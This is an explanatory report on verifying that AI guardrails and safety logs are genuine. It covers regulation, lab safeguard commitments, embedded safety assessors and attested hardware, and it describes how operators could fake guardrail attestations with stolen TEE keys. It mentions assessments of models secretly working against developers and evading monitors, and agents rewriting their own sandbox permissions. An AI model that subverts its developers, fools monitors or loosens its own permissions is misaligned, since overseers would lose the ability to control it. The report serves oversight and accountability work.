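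California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer, even by insiders. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company uses for both the California law and the EU Code, lists encryption, continuous monitoring, multi-factor login, approval by several people and detailed logging for unreleased weights. An operator could apply the same controls to a threshold file, which is far smaller and easier to guard than the weights.

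The framework also says that SOC 2 Type II evaluations, in which an outside accountant tests whether a company's controls worked over a period of months, support OpenAI's security programme. The company chooses which systems and controls are in scope, so a customer would have to read the report to find out whether guardrail settings were included.

Illinois SB 315 concerns annual audits, and California's 2026 auditor laws concern the people who carry out audits. A yearly audit means that someone independent reads the records, but it does not make the record-keeping independent. If a harness leaves out a response in March, that response will still be missing from the records when the auditor reads them in December.

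### NIST's controls for ordinary computer systems

Standards written for ordinary software already cover much of what a wrapper needs. US federal agencies must follow SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), but it is optional for most other organisations. NIST sorts systems into low, moderate and high categories by how much damage a failure would do, and sets a baseline of controls for each.

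| Control | What it requires | Use in a wrapper | Baselines that include it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AU-9 | Protect logs and logging tools from unauthorised access, change and deletion, and alert someone if it happens | Keep the harness and its administrators from editing guardrail logs | Low, moderate and high |
| AU-10 | Produce evidence that a person, or a process acting for that person, took an action | Signed approval of a new threshold | High |
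| SI-7 | Use tools that detect unauthorised changes to software and information | Compare the hashes of classifiers, templates and rule files with approved values | Moderate and high |
| AC-25 | Enforce access rules through a reference monitor | A gate that every tool call must pass | None |

AC-25 repeats Anderson's three requirements from 1972 almost word for word. No NIST baseline includes it, so it is optional even for an agency with a high-impact system. Leaving it out is probably realistic, given how few systems could meet it, but it also means that an operator can follow a baseline in full and still have a gate that some tool calls bypass.

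AU-9 has optional additions that match the designs in earlier sections. One requires write-once media, and another requires two people to approve the deletion of logs. A third, which is part of the high baseline, requires the organisation to store log records on a physically different system from the one they describe. This protects the records from an intruder who takes over the harness. But the same organisation may run both systems, and the second stores only what the first sends it, so if aider drops a reply before writing its log, the copy will lack the reply too.

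SP 800-53 also calls for independent assessors in the moderate and high baselines. They may come from another part of the same organisation if they are impartial, so they would do little to reassure an outside customer.

SI-7 is weak when the threat is the operator, because it covers only unauthorised changes and the operator decides which hashes are approved. If two engineers approve a threshold of 0.90, the integrity check will report no violation.

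### Standards still in draft

Two standards on logging for AI systems were close to completion in autumn 2026. ISO/IEC 24970, from the main international standards bodies, had been at the final-draft stage since 28 August. prEN 18229-1, a European draft, was awaiting approval in late September. The European standard could have more legal effect, because if the European Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it will be presumed to meet the AI Act requirements it covers.

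AIMS, an IETF working group draft, covers how AI agents identify themselves and get permission to act. It is the clearest of these texts on protecting logs because it requires audit records to be tamper-evident. The requirement applies to anyone who claims to implement the draft, but it creates no legal duty.

AIMS also requires a grant from the authorization server for approval, so a confirmation in the agent's own chat window is not enough. An operator that follows the draft therefore already has a second program recording some of what happened, and an auditor could use its log as described for the March emails.

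Its minimum audit fields are less helpful. Zhao and colleagues point out that the seven fields include the requested action but not the arguments that determine its effect. In the invoice example, a log could contain "send email" without the recipient's address and still have every required field. If a router changed the address, the log would look the same. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security advice, asks operators to log these arguments.

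NIST has also drafted templates for documenting datasets and models, in AI 300-1. The draft leaves whole systems to future work, so the templates have no dedicated field for the approval gate or the rules for tool calls. A developer who fully completed the current template would still leave most of the wrapper undocumented. Zhao has proposed adding a question about what decides whether a model's proposed action takes effect.

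### What OpenAI and Anthropic have promised about safeguards

The laboratories' own commitments are more specific about current models than the law is, but most concern training or internal use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argues that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for its results. OpenAI's long-term aim is a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable, like those used in aviation or nuclear power.

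One of OpenAI's guidelines is to store agents' transcripts in a tamper-proof way, for example in write-once storage accounts. The Indian Express reports that this is meant to make investigations reliable and prevent accidental edits. The guidelines also call for live monitoring that can alert a person on duty and pause a run automatically. They apply only to reinforcement-learning training and explicitly exclude internal and external deployment, so a customer cannot cite them to demand a write-once log of what a deployed output classifier did. Even with such a log, the customer would depend on OpenAI to record everything if OpenAI also administered the storage account.

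In November, OpenAI gave a broader account of its safeguards, which have four layers: alignment (training the model to act as intended), sandboxing, safeguards that block actions, and monitoring. The balance between them changes as a model moves from research to employee use to release. During training, when OpenAI is least sure of the model's alignment, it relies more on sandboxes and monitors, and it trains frontier models without live internet access. A model has to pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. OpenAI says its internal Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, with oversight from a board committee, but doesn't promise that the group will review every decision.

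The company also says it monitors all internal deployments that use tools, and most other deployments, both internal and external. A customer cannot tell from "most" whether a particular service is covered.

One change does apply an old principle about bypassing checks. ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of the November account, describes a "Control Room" that can stop research workloads from producing further output within 35 seconds of a stop command. OpenAI put it in the infrastructure that runs the models, so research jobs do not each need their own stop mechanism and a team cannot leave it out by accident.

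OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* describes a default that protects part of a deployed product's wrapper from the agent. Codex can edit files in a project, but the folder with its own settings is read-only, so the commands it runs cannot loosen its permissions by rewriting the configuration. Network access is also off by default. OpenAI acknowledges that the agent could still put malicious code in a locally installed package, which the user's editor might later run outside the sandbox. Users can also change the permissions, so the defaults give outsiders no guarantee about how a particular copy was configured.

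Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company has since rewritten, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board. Such a rule makes it harder for one executive to lower the company's stated standard. It does not cover who may change a classifier's threshold, exempt an account or edit the constitution from which the classifier learns, because an engineer can do any of these without changing the policy.

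### Who may look inside

In late September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other large laboratories signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the signatories committed to independent external auditors and that the oversight is voluntary. Anthropic and OpenAI had also promised to admit "embedded evaluators", outside experts who work inside a laboratory and see more than a finished model.

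Anthropic says its embedded evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's. They could watch training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys models. The first evaluator is Accenture, a consulting firm whose specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would fund their own work, which would remove one source of pressure.

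OpenAI published its expectations for safety assessors before choosing any. It set out four areas and seven principles, one of which gives the company time to fix findings before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This delay is sensible for a working jailbreak, which attackers could use the same day. It is harder to justify for a finding that a guardrail did not run last month, since publishing that would not help anyone attack the service.

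On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said the work supports its commitments under the White House accord.

| Assessor | Subject | Access | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models, training data, evaluation results, records of interventions, monitoring systems and some researchers | Four months, and OpenAI selects the staff |
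| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Internal models and systems, which OpenAI calls "deep access" | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | One run, with a broader look at monitoring still under negotiation |
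| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety-case documents and some researchers | Six weeks, with no publication of results about internal-only models |

OpenAI says these first assessments focus on training and internal use, so none of the four is meant to determine whether customers' requests pass through the guardrails OpenAI describes.

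thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but finds that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. He also doubts that the access meets the pledge Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made in September. Altman had promised "employee-like access". An OpenAI employee can read the company's internal Slack messages, and the assessors cannot, according to Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale, whom Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

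OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. This is a fair point about a first attempt. Laboratories also have reasons to restrict outsiders, who might pass trade secrets to a rival or reveal how a safeguard works. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects more to OpenAI's control over the assessments, because the company can approve research team members in many cases and sets different terms for each assessor. Both positions can be right, since an assessor can do useful work under terms that leave the company in control.

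Apollo's publication terms let readers see some of the gaps. It plans two reports, which will include the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how each removal affects its conclusions. It can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal.

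One claim Apollo will assess is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. The evidence comes largely from monitoring systems that OpenAI runs. A recorded attempt would let Apollo show that the claim is false, but the claim would be hard to establish from an absence of records, as with any party's own log. Apollo can reduce the doubt by testing how often the monitors miss staged attempts. It will also assess a claim about whether the reasoning behind subversion attempts would be detectable.

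Earlier outside work has shown that this kind of access can be useful. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that two safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring during a pilot review, and that OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its live safeguards.

### Does any text name an independent record-keeper?

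The main texts differ in force as well as in subject:

| Text | Force | Protection from modification | Logging | Protection of logs | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk duties | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Against outsiders | Yes | Not explicit | Seldom for Annex III uses |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary route to meeting binding duties | Strongest for weights | Documentation of risks and safeguards | No specific rule for guardrail logs | Yes, with exceptions |
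| NIST SP 800-53 | Binding on US federal agencies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Impartial assessors, possibly in-house |
| AIMS | Draft | Policies must have versions | Yes | Tamper-evident | Leaves the criteria to each deployment |
| OpenAI's 2026 commitments | Voluntary | Mostly in training, plus product defaults | Training transcripts | Write-once storage for those transcripts | Training and internal use |

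None of these five requires a party outside the operator's control to write a second record of what the system did. Articles 19 and 26 of the AI Act require both the provider and the deployer to keep logs, but these are logs that the AI system itself generates. If the provider and deployer are different companies, a customer could compare their copies, but both would lack anything the system failed to record.

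The separate storage system in NIST's high baseline has the same limitation. AIMS comes closer to overcoming it because its authorization server is a second writer for permissions. But the server does not record whether the agent acted, and the operator may be the one running it.

Zhao and colleagues propose that standards require each deployment to name a second writer for every class of consequential action and to compare the two records routinely. The second writer might be a gateway that another company controls for a chat service, or the mail service for the invoice assistant. The rule could be a few lines long and need not mention hash chains, enclaves or any other technology.

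### How much detail to make binding

The strongest reason for binding rules is that operators that pay for independent records are at a disadvantage until their competitors have to do the same. The terms of a voluntary promise can also be narrower than its announcement, as the dispute over "employee-like access" illustrates. OpenAI itself, in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, asks governments to require developers, companies that host models, deployers and users to secure the systems they control.

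General wording also leaves too much room for interpretation. "Automatic recording of events" could mean a full record of each guardrail decision or one line each time the service starts. After an incident, an operator and an auditor could argue for months about which was meant, and by then the missing records can't be created. A rule that specifies in advance which records are required and who or what must write them would prevent much of that argument. It would also let small operators comply without hiring a lawyer to interpret terms such as "appropriate".

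A detailed rule can require the wrong thing or quickly become outdated. Aider's falsified logs would have complied with a law that required only a hash-chained log. A rule that prescribed particular hardware would have aged quickly. *Attestable Audits* (2025) relied on an enclave without a GPU, which slowed audits, and *PAL\*M* removed most of that delay a year later. Lawmakers who wrote requirements around the first design might have exempted large models because auditing them seemed impractical.

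Embedded assessment is at an even earlier stage. If a regulator copied the November terms into law, it could make six weeks and a list of approved employees the permanent standard. OpenAI expects its training guidelines to change with experience, and argues that policy should start with safeguards already agreed on and get stricter later. That argument is reasonable for methods, but a company that prefers light rules also has an interest in making it.

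A law could require an operator to state which policy applied, which responses it covered, which records would settle a dispute, and who outside the operator's control wrote one of those records. Technical standards could specify the hash function, the storage and the isolated hardware, which change more quickly, so that standards bodies could revise them without new legislation. The law would also need to limit what the outside party may keep and for how long.

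A large laboratory can pay an outside gateway company, but a two-person firm that resells a model may not be able to afford one. The duty could start with services above a certain size, or with actions that another company already records, such as payments and emails. For those actions, the law would mostly need to give auditors access to the existing records.

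## What must still be trusted

The trusted computing base of a system is everything that has to behave correctly for its security guarantee to hold. Suppose the invoice assistant has all the protections described so far. An attested enclave runs its guardrails from a reproducible build, two people sign every change to the settings, an outside company holds hourly checkpoints of the log, and the mail service keeps its own record of what it sent. The operator would have trouble skipping a guardrail without leaving evidence, but a customer would still rely on everything in this table:

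| Relied on | What fails if it is wrong | Who would notice | What reduces the reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker and cloud provider | Attestations can name a program that never ran | Probably nobody outside, because the signatures are genuine | Evidence of the machine's location, a list of permitted processors, a second vendor |
| Wrapper code and build tools | The approved program contains a flaw or back door | A code reviewer, or someone who builds it with different tools | Little code, reproducible builds, several reviewers |
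| The customer's verifier | It accepts forged or outdated evidence | Nobody, until someone gives it a bad attestation | Regular tests with altered attestations, a second verifier |
| Outside model services | A cheaper or altered classifier gives the verdict | Someone who compares its answers with a known copy | Running the classifier in the enclave |
| The guardrail's judgement | Harmful responses pass | Users who receive them, and testers with labelled examples | Published error rates, a second guardrail |
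| The policy's authors | The wrapper faithfully enforces a bad rule | People the rule harms, and experts who read it | A public policy, outside review |
| The keeper of checkpoints | The operator can rewrite the log with the keeper's help | Anyone who kept an earlier checkpoint | Several unrelated keepers |
| People who hold signing keys | Someone approves weak settings or a bad release | Readers of a public log of releases | Signatures from more than one organisation |

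Most of these failures leave every hash and signature valid. Researchers have measured two of them in some detail, the hardware's and the guardrail's.

### Keys taken from up-to-date machines

In October 2025, *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, showed that someone with physical access to an Intel server could extract the secret keys used for its attestations. The equipment cost under $1,000, whereas earlier work had estimated around $170,000 for such a set-up. The servers had every current security update, and Intel's verification rated them fully trusted.

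With such a key, the researchers could sign an attestation for any program, whether or not it was running in an enclave. They also passed off an NVIDIA GPU's attestation from another computer as their own, so they could run GPU workloads without protection and still pass the check.

A dishonest operator with a stolen signing key could answer customers from an unguarded model and still send each of them a signed statement with the approved measurement, the right nonce and the correct hash of the response. Compromising one server would be enough, because the stolen key can sign statements about programs on any machine.

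The result for AMD is narrower. On AMD's Zen 5 server processors, the team extracted a program's signing key from a protected virtual machine, but they do not report extracting the keys that sign AMD's attestations.

Intel has indicated that it cannot change the memory encryption in current processors with an update, so the weakness will last as long as the machines do. Intel deliberately accepted weaker protection in order to support more memory. Its earlier, stronger version for PCs supported only 512 megabytes, while the server version supports up to a terabyte. Even a classifier the size of Llama Guard 3 needs several gigabytes, so it would not have fitted in the earlier version.

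### What the chip makers promise

Intel and AMD both published notices on 28 October 2025, the day of the disclosure. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) maintains the company's earlier position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations.

Little had changed by April 2026, when Intel (2026) revised its technical paper on memory protection. Intel claims to protect the confidentiality and integrity of memory from malicious software, and to prevent such software from replaying memory, which means putting old data back. It claims only partial confidentiality against physical attacks, and no protection from physical replay. Protection of integrity against physical attacks is partial in the stronger of two modes and absent in the weaker one.

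Intel's advice on two related attacks is that anyone relying on a machine should understand how well it is physically protected. On its product page *Confidential AI Solutions*, NVIDIA offers protection "regardless of where the platform or workload is running". Customers would do better to follow Intel's advice, because Chuang and colleagues passed NVIDIA's attestation, among other checks, with an unprotected workload.

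### Why it matters who has the machine

Chip makers design server TEEs for customers who trust the data centre to guard its machines but don't want to trust the software on them. Chuang and colleagues point out that many applications use TEEs to avoid trusting the operator at all. If the operator owns the servers, these applications still have to trust it to guard the hardware.

By contrast, when an AI company rents from a large cloud provider, its staff can't open the server without help from someone inside the data centre. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of Ritual, which itself uses TEEs, describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control at Google's sites. Attaching equipment to a live server there would involve several people, any of whom might report it.

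An attestation is also more believable when the guardrail is cheap to run, because the operator has less to gain from faking it. Suppose running a model costs an operator $100,000 a month. Classifiers as expensive as Anthropic's first ones would add $23,700, so an operator who dropped them would recover the $1,000 spent on equipment within two days. If classifiers add only 1%, as the newer estimate suggests, dropping them would save $1,000 a month, which would hardly be worth the risk of an employee revealing the fraud.

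### Evidence of where a machine is

An ordinary attestation identifies the program but not the building where the machine running it is located. An operator could show customers an attestation from a guarded data centre while running their work on a machine in its own office.

*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, 2025) proposes to close this gap by tying the enclave's attestation to evidence from a Trusted Platform Module, a separate security component of the machine. The customer can then check that both come from the same physical computer and that it is in a known data centre. The paper proves that the design works in a formal model even if all the host's software is malicious.

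Another option is a list of specific processors in places the customer considers safe. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are introducing location checks or such lists. Intel has also specified a way for a data centre's owner to sign the identity of each processor it controls, but according to the Ritual essay, the tools for this had not yet shipped.

All of these methods require trust in whoever controls the data centre. If an operator runs its own data centre, its signature on its own processors won't reassure a customer who already suspects it. That customer would need the operator to run the guardrail in someone else's data centre, or an independent witness to inspect the machines.

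### What the cloud providers leave uncheckable

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* also compares what the three largest cloud providers let a customer verify:

- **Google** uses Intel's standard attestation, but adds no signature that places the machine in a Google data centre. It publishes the firmware that starts the virtual machine without the source code, so nobody outside can rebuild it.
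- **Microsoft** signs a statement that the machine is in its Azure cloud. The hardware measures a layer of Microsoft software instead of the customer's system. Microsoft has published that layer's source, but customers can't confirm that the running copy matches it.
- **Amazon** uses one signature for both the program and its location, which is the simplest to check. Nitro doesn't encrypt memory, though, so it offers no protection against an Amazon insider with physical access.

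The essay concludes that customers have to trust the cloud provider in all three cases. This undercuts the reproducible builds described earlier, because a customer might rebuild the guardrail perfectly on her own computer and still be unable to rebuild or read the firmware underneath it.

Outside experts have also examined only part of the hardware. Google reviewed version 1.5 of Intel's TDX without the unavailable source code of one component, and excluded attacks that infer secrets from a program's pattern of memory use. NVIDIA's protected mode is mostly closed, so *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) relies on speculation for the parts that experiments could not test.

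### Using hardware from several vendors

An operator can run the same guardrail on an Intel machine in one cloud and an AMD machine in another, and release a response only if both attest that it passed. Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance of compromising each system, independently. To forge an approval, the attacker now has to compromise both, with a probability of

0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04%.

The customer's emails become less safe, because both systems now hold a copy. The probability that the attacker compromises at least one of them is

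1 − 0.98² ≈ 4%.

Adding a second vendor makes forgery much harder but theft about twice as likely. The operator can limit the damage from theft by sending the second system only what it needs. For example, a gate that checks email recipients needs the proposed address but not the rest of the mailbox. The operator could also split each secret so that no single system holds all of it, but computing on split data is slow.

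The gain from a second vendor is probably smaller than calculated above, because the same kind of cheap equipment worked against both Intel and AMD machines, so the two risks are not independent. If the guardrail needs GPUs, both copies may also depend on NVIDIA. The operator has to pay for every check twice, and small rounding differences could make the copies disagree about scores near the threshold.

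Governments might also force companies to reveal secrets. The Ritual essay notes that the United States issued over 11,000 national security letters in 2023, which demand records and usually forbid the recipient from telling the customer. It also suggests, as speculation, that Intel and AMD keep the root keys for their processors and that a government could demand them. National security letters cover only certain kinds of records, so a demand for signing keys would probably need a different legal basis. If such a demand succeeded, keeping copies of a secret in other countries would not protect it if one of the affected machines also held a copy.

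### The verifier and the build tools

A customer's verifier can fail unnoticed, because one that accepts every attestation looks the same as a working one until it receives a bad attestation. Customers can test for this by regularly sending it one attestation with a wrong measurement, one with an old nonce and one with an invalid signature, and confirming that it rejects all three. They should also be wary of a verifier that the operator supplies, such as a web page with a green tick, because relying on it means taking the operator's word again.

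Some verifiers ask the chip maker whether a device is still approved and cache the answer. A service that caches answers for a day could accept a GPU for almost a day after NVIDIA has revoked its approval. NVIDIA requires companies that pass on its results to publish how often they cache them and to tell their users promptly about any revocation.

Compromised build tools can be just as hard to notice. If a compiler secretly adds a back door, everyone who rebuilds the guardrail with that compiler gets the same image and the same measurement, so the comparison succeeds, and the source code contains nothing suspicious. An auditor can reduce this risk by building the compiler with a second, unrelated one and checking whether the results agree. Few customers will do this themselves, so most would need to rely on someone who has.

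### How much an attested guardrail misses

Jin and colleagues measured the accuracy of the two guardrails in their system. One of them, Llama Guard 3, caught 54% of the unsafe content in examples from ToxicChat, a public dataset of conversations. At that rate, about 46 of every 100 unsafe responses would reach the customer, each with a valid proof that the guardrail had run. Llama Guard 3 also flagged 11% of the safe items.

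The value of such a proof to a customer depends on how common unsafe responses are. Suppose 100 of an assistant's 10,000 responses are unsafe. The guardrail passes 46 of those and 8,811 of the safe ones, so about 0.5% of the responses customers receive are unsafe, compared with 1% without the guardrail. With the proof, a customer can know that the risk has been roughly halved. The guardrail also blocks 1,089 safe responses.

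Loki, the fact checker, caught 81% of the false answers in its test and wrongly rejected 39% of the true ones.

A second guardrail with the same recall as Llama Guard would reduce the 46 misses to about 21 if its mistakes were unrelated to Llama Guard's, but classifiers trained on similar data are unlikely to make unrelated mistakes. All these figures also assume that nobody has practised evading the guardrail, which a dishonest developer can do because it is public.

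### What formal verification could prove

Instead of counting errors on examples, *Beyond Red-Teaming* tries to prove that a classifier makes no errors in a defined region, using the boxes described earlier. Each classifier turns a text into a list of numbers x. Its last layer then computes the score

σ(w·x + b),

where w and b are values learned in training and σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. The researchers draw a box around the lists for known toxic texts, with limits lᵢ and uᵢ for the i-th number. They then calculate the lowest value that any point in the box can produce:

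z = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b

Because σ always rises with its input, the classifier flags everything in the box if σ(z) is above the threshold.

Suppose each list has two numbers, the weights are 2 and −1, and b is 0. If the first number ranges from 1 to 3 and the second from 0 to 4, the lowest value is 2 × 1 − 4 = −2, which gives a score of 0.12. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier would miss that point, so it isn't guaranteed to flag every point in this box. In a smaller box, where the first number ranges from 2 to 3 and the second from 0 to 1, the lowest value is 2 × 2 − 1 = 3 and the score is 0.95, so the classifier provably flags every point inside.

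None of the real boxes passed. The boxes drawn around all the toxic texts at once failed because they included some texts that the classifier already misses. Those texts scored between 0.002 and 0.070, far below any of the thresholds. An ordinary test on the same texts would also have revealed the problem.

The second method gives a percentage. The researchers fit a probability distribution to the toxic texts' lists and calculate how much of it the classifier flags. They did this at a balanced threshold and at a cautious one, set low enough to catch all 100 toxic texts in a separate test. The last column, which follows from the precision and recall they report, adds what the lower threshold costs:

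| Classifier | Coverage, balanced threshold | Coverage, cautious threshold | Harmless texts flagged, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 55% | 100% | 6, rising to 59 |
| GPT-2 | 90% | 98% | 25, rising to 83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80% | 80% | 3 (both thresholds are the same) |

BERT's 100% is of little practical use, because an operator would have to block more than half of the harmless texts to get it. The Llama classifier did best in ordinary testing but was the hardest to prove anything about. A single box built from its known toxic texts contained only 23% of the new ones, so even a successful proof would not have covered most of the texts the classifier is meant to catch.

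The coverage figures describe a mathematical model of toxic texts and are not detection rates for real messages. The proofs also cover only the last layer of each classifier, so they would not detect a flaw in how the earlier layers turn words into numbers. Harms missing from the examples, such as help with weapons, have no region and no guarantee. For now, this kind of proof seems more useful for finding a badly chosen threshold than for reassuring a customer.

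### Does attestation remove trust or move it?

Jin and colleagues argue that attestation spares customers from trusting an extra organisation, because the agent's developer already uses a cloud provider, which can vouch for the guardrail in place of a separate auditor. Chuang and colleagues reply, in effect, that this only works if customers have good reason to trust the cloud provider, and they advise users to make sure they have it.

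The same dispute arose under the Ritual essay. One reader objected that its first half explains why nobody should rely on TEEs for valuable things, particularly against governments, while its second half recommends a few large cloud providers. The reader asked whether the message was simply to trust Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The author replied that the essay recommends those providers because the attacks need physical access, which a guarded data centre prevents, but conceded that the risk from governments remains.

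The essay also quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on this technology at Google. She thinks it is a mistake to try to remove the machine's host entirely from the list of trusted parties. In her view, confidential computing is meant to make it technically too expensive to force a provider to disclose customers' data.

On this evidence, attestation moves trust to fewer parties, which can still be a large improvement. A small AI company saves money whenever it skips a classifier, while a cloud provider such as Amazon gains almost nothing from helping it do so and would put a much larger business at risk. The improvement is less certain when the cloud provider is a major investor in the AI company, as Amazon is in Anthropic.

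Concentrating trust creates its own risk. If customers of a thousand AI services all rely on the same signing system, one failure affects all of them, whereas one bad auditor among a thousand would affect only its own clients.

### Can a valid proof mislead?

Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent whose developer has found a way past the guardrail. The agent gives false advice, the guardrail approves it, and the customer receives a genuine proof. Without the proof, she might have been more careful. This is the main argument against showing such proofs to ordinary users, who could easily read "guardrail verified" as "safe".

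The researchers accept that the risk is real, but argue that honest developers need a way to distinguish themselves from those who merely claim to have guardrails, and that proofs let users compare agents. They recommend that users accept proofs only for guardrails that the research community considers best practice, based on shared benchmarks and attempts to break the guardrails. Most users will never examine a guardrail themselves and would rely on the community's judgement.

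The first answer is persuasive for a business customer who knows what Llama Guard is. The second depends on a list of approved guardrails, and whoever maintains that list would become another party in the trusted computing base. The list would also need frequent updates, because a public guardrail gets weaker as people learn to bypass it.

The study did not test how users understand the proof, so the size of the risk is unknown. A simple precaution would be to show the error rate next to the proof, for example in a notice that Llama Guard 3 checked this reply and that the model missed 46% of unsafe content in one test. Operators have little reason to choose that wording, so whoever defines the format of the proof would probably have to require it.
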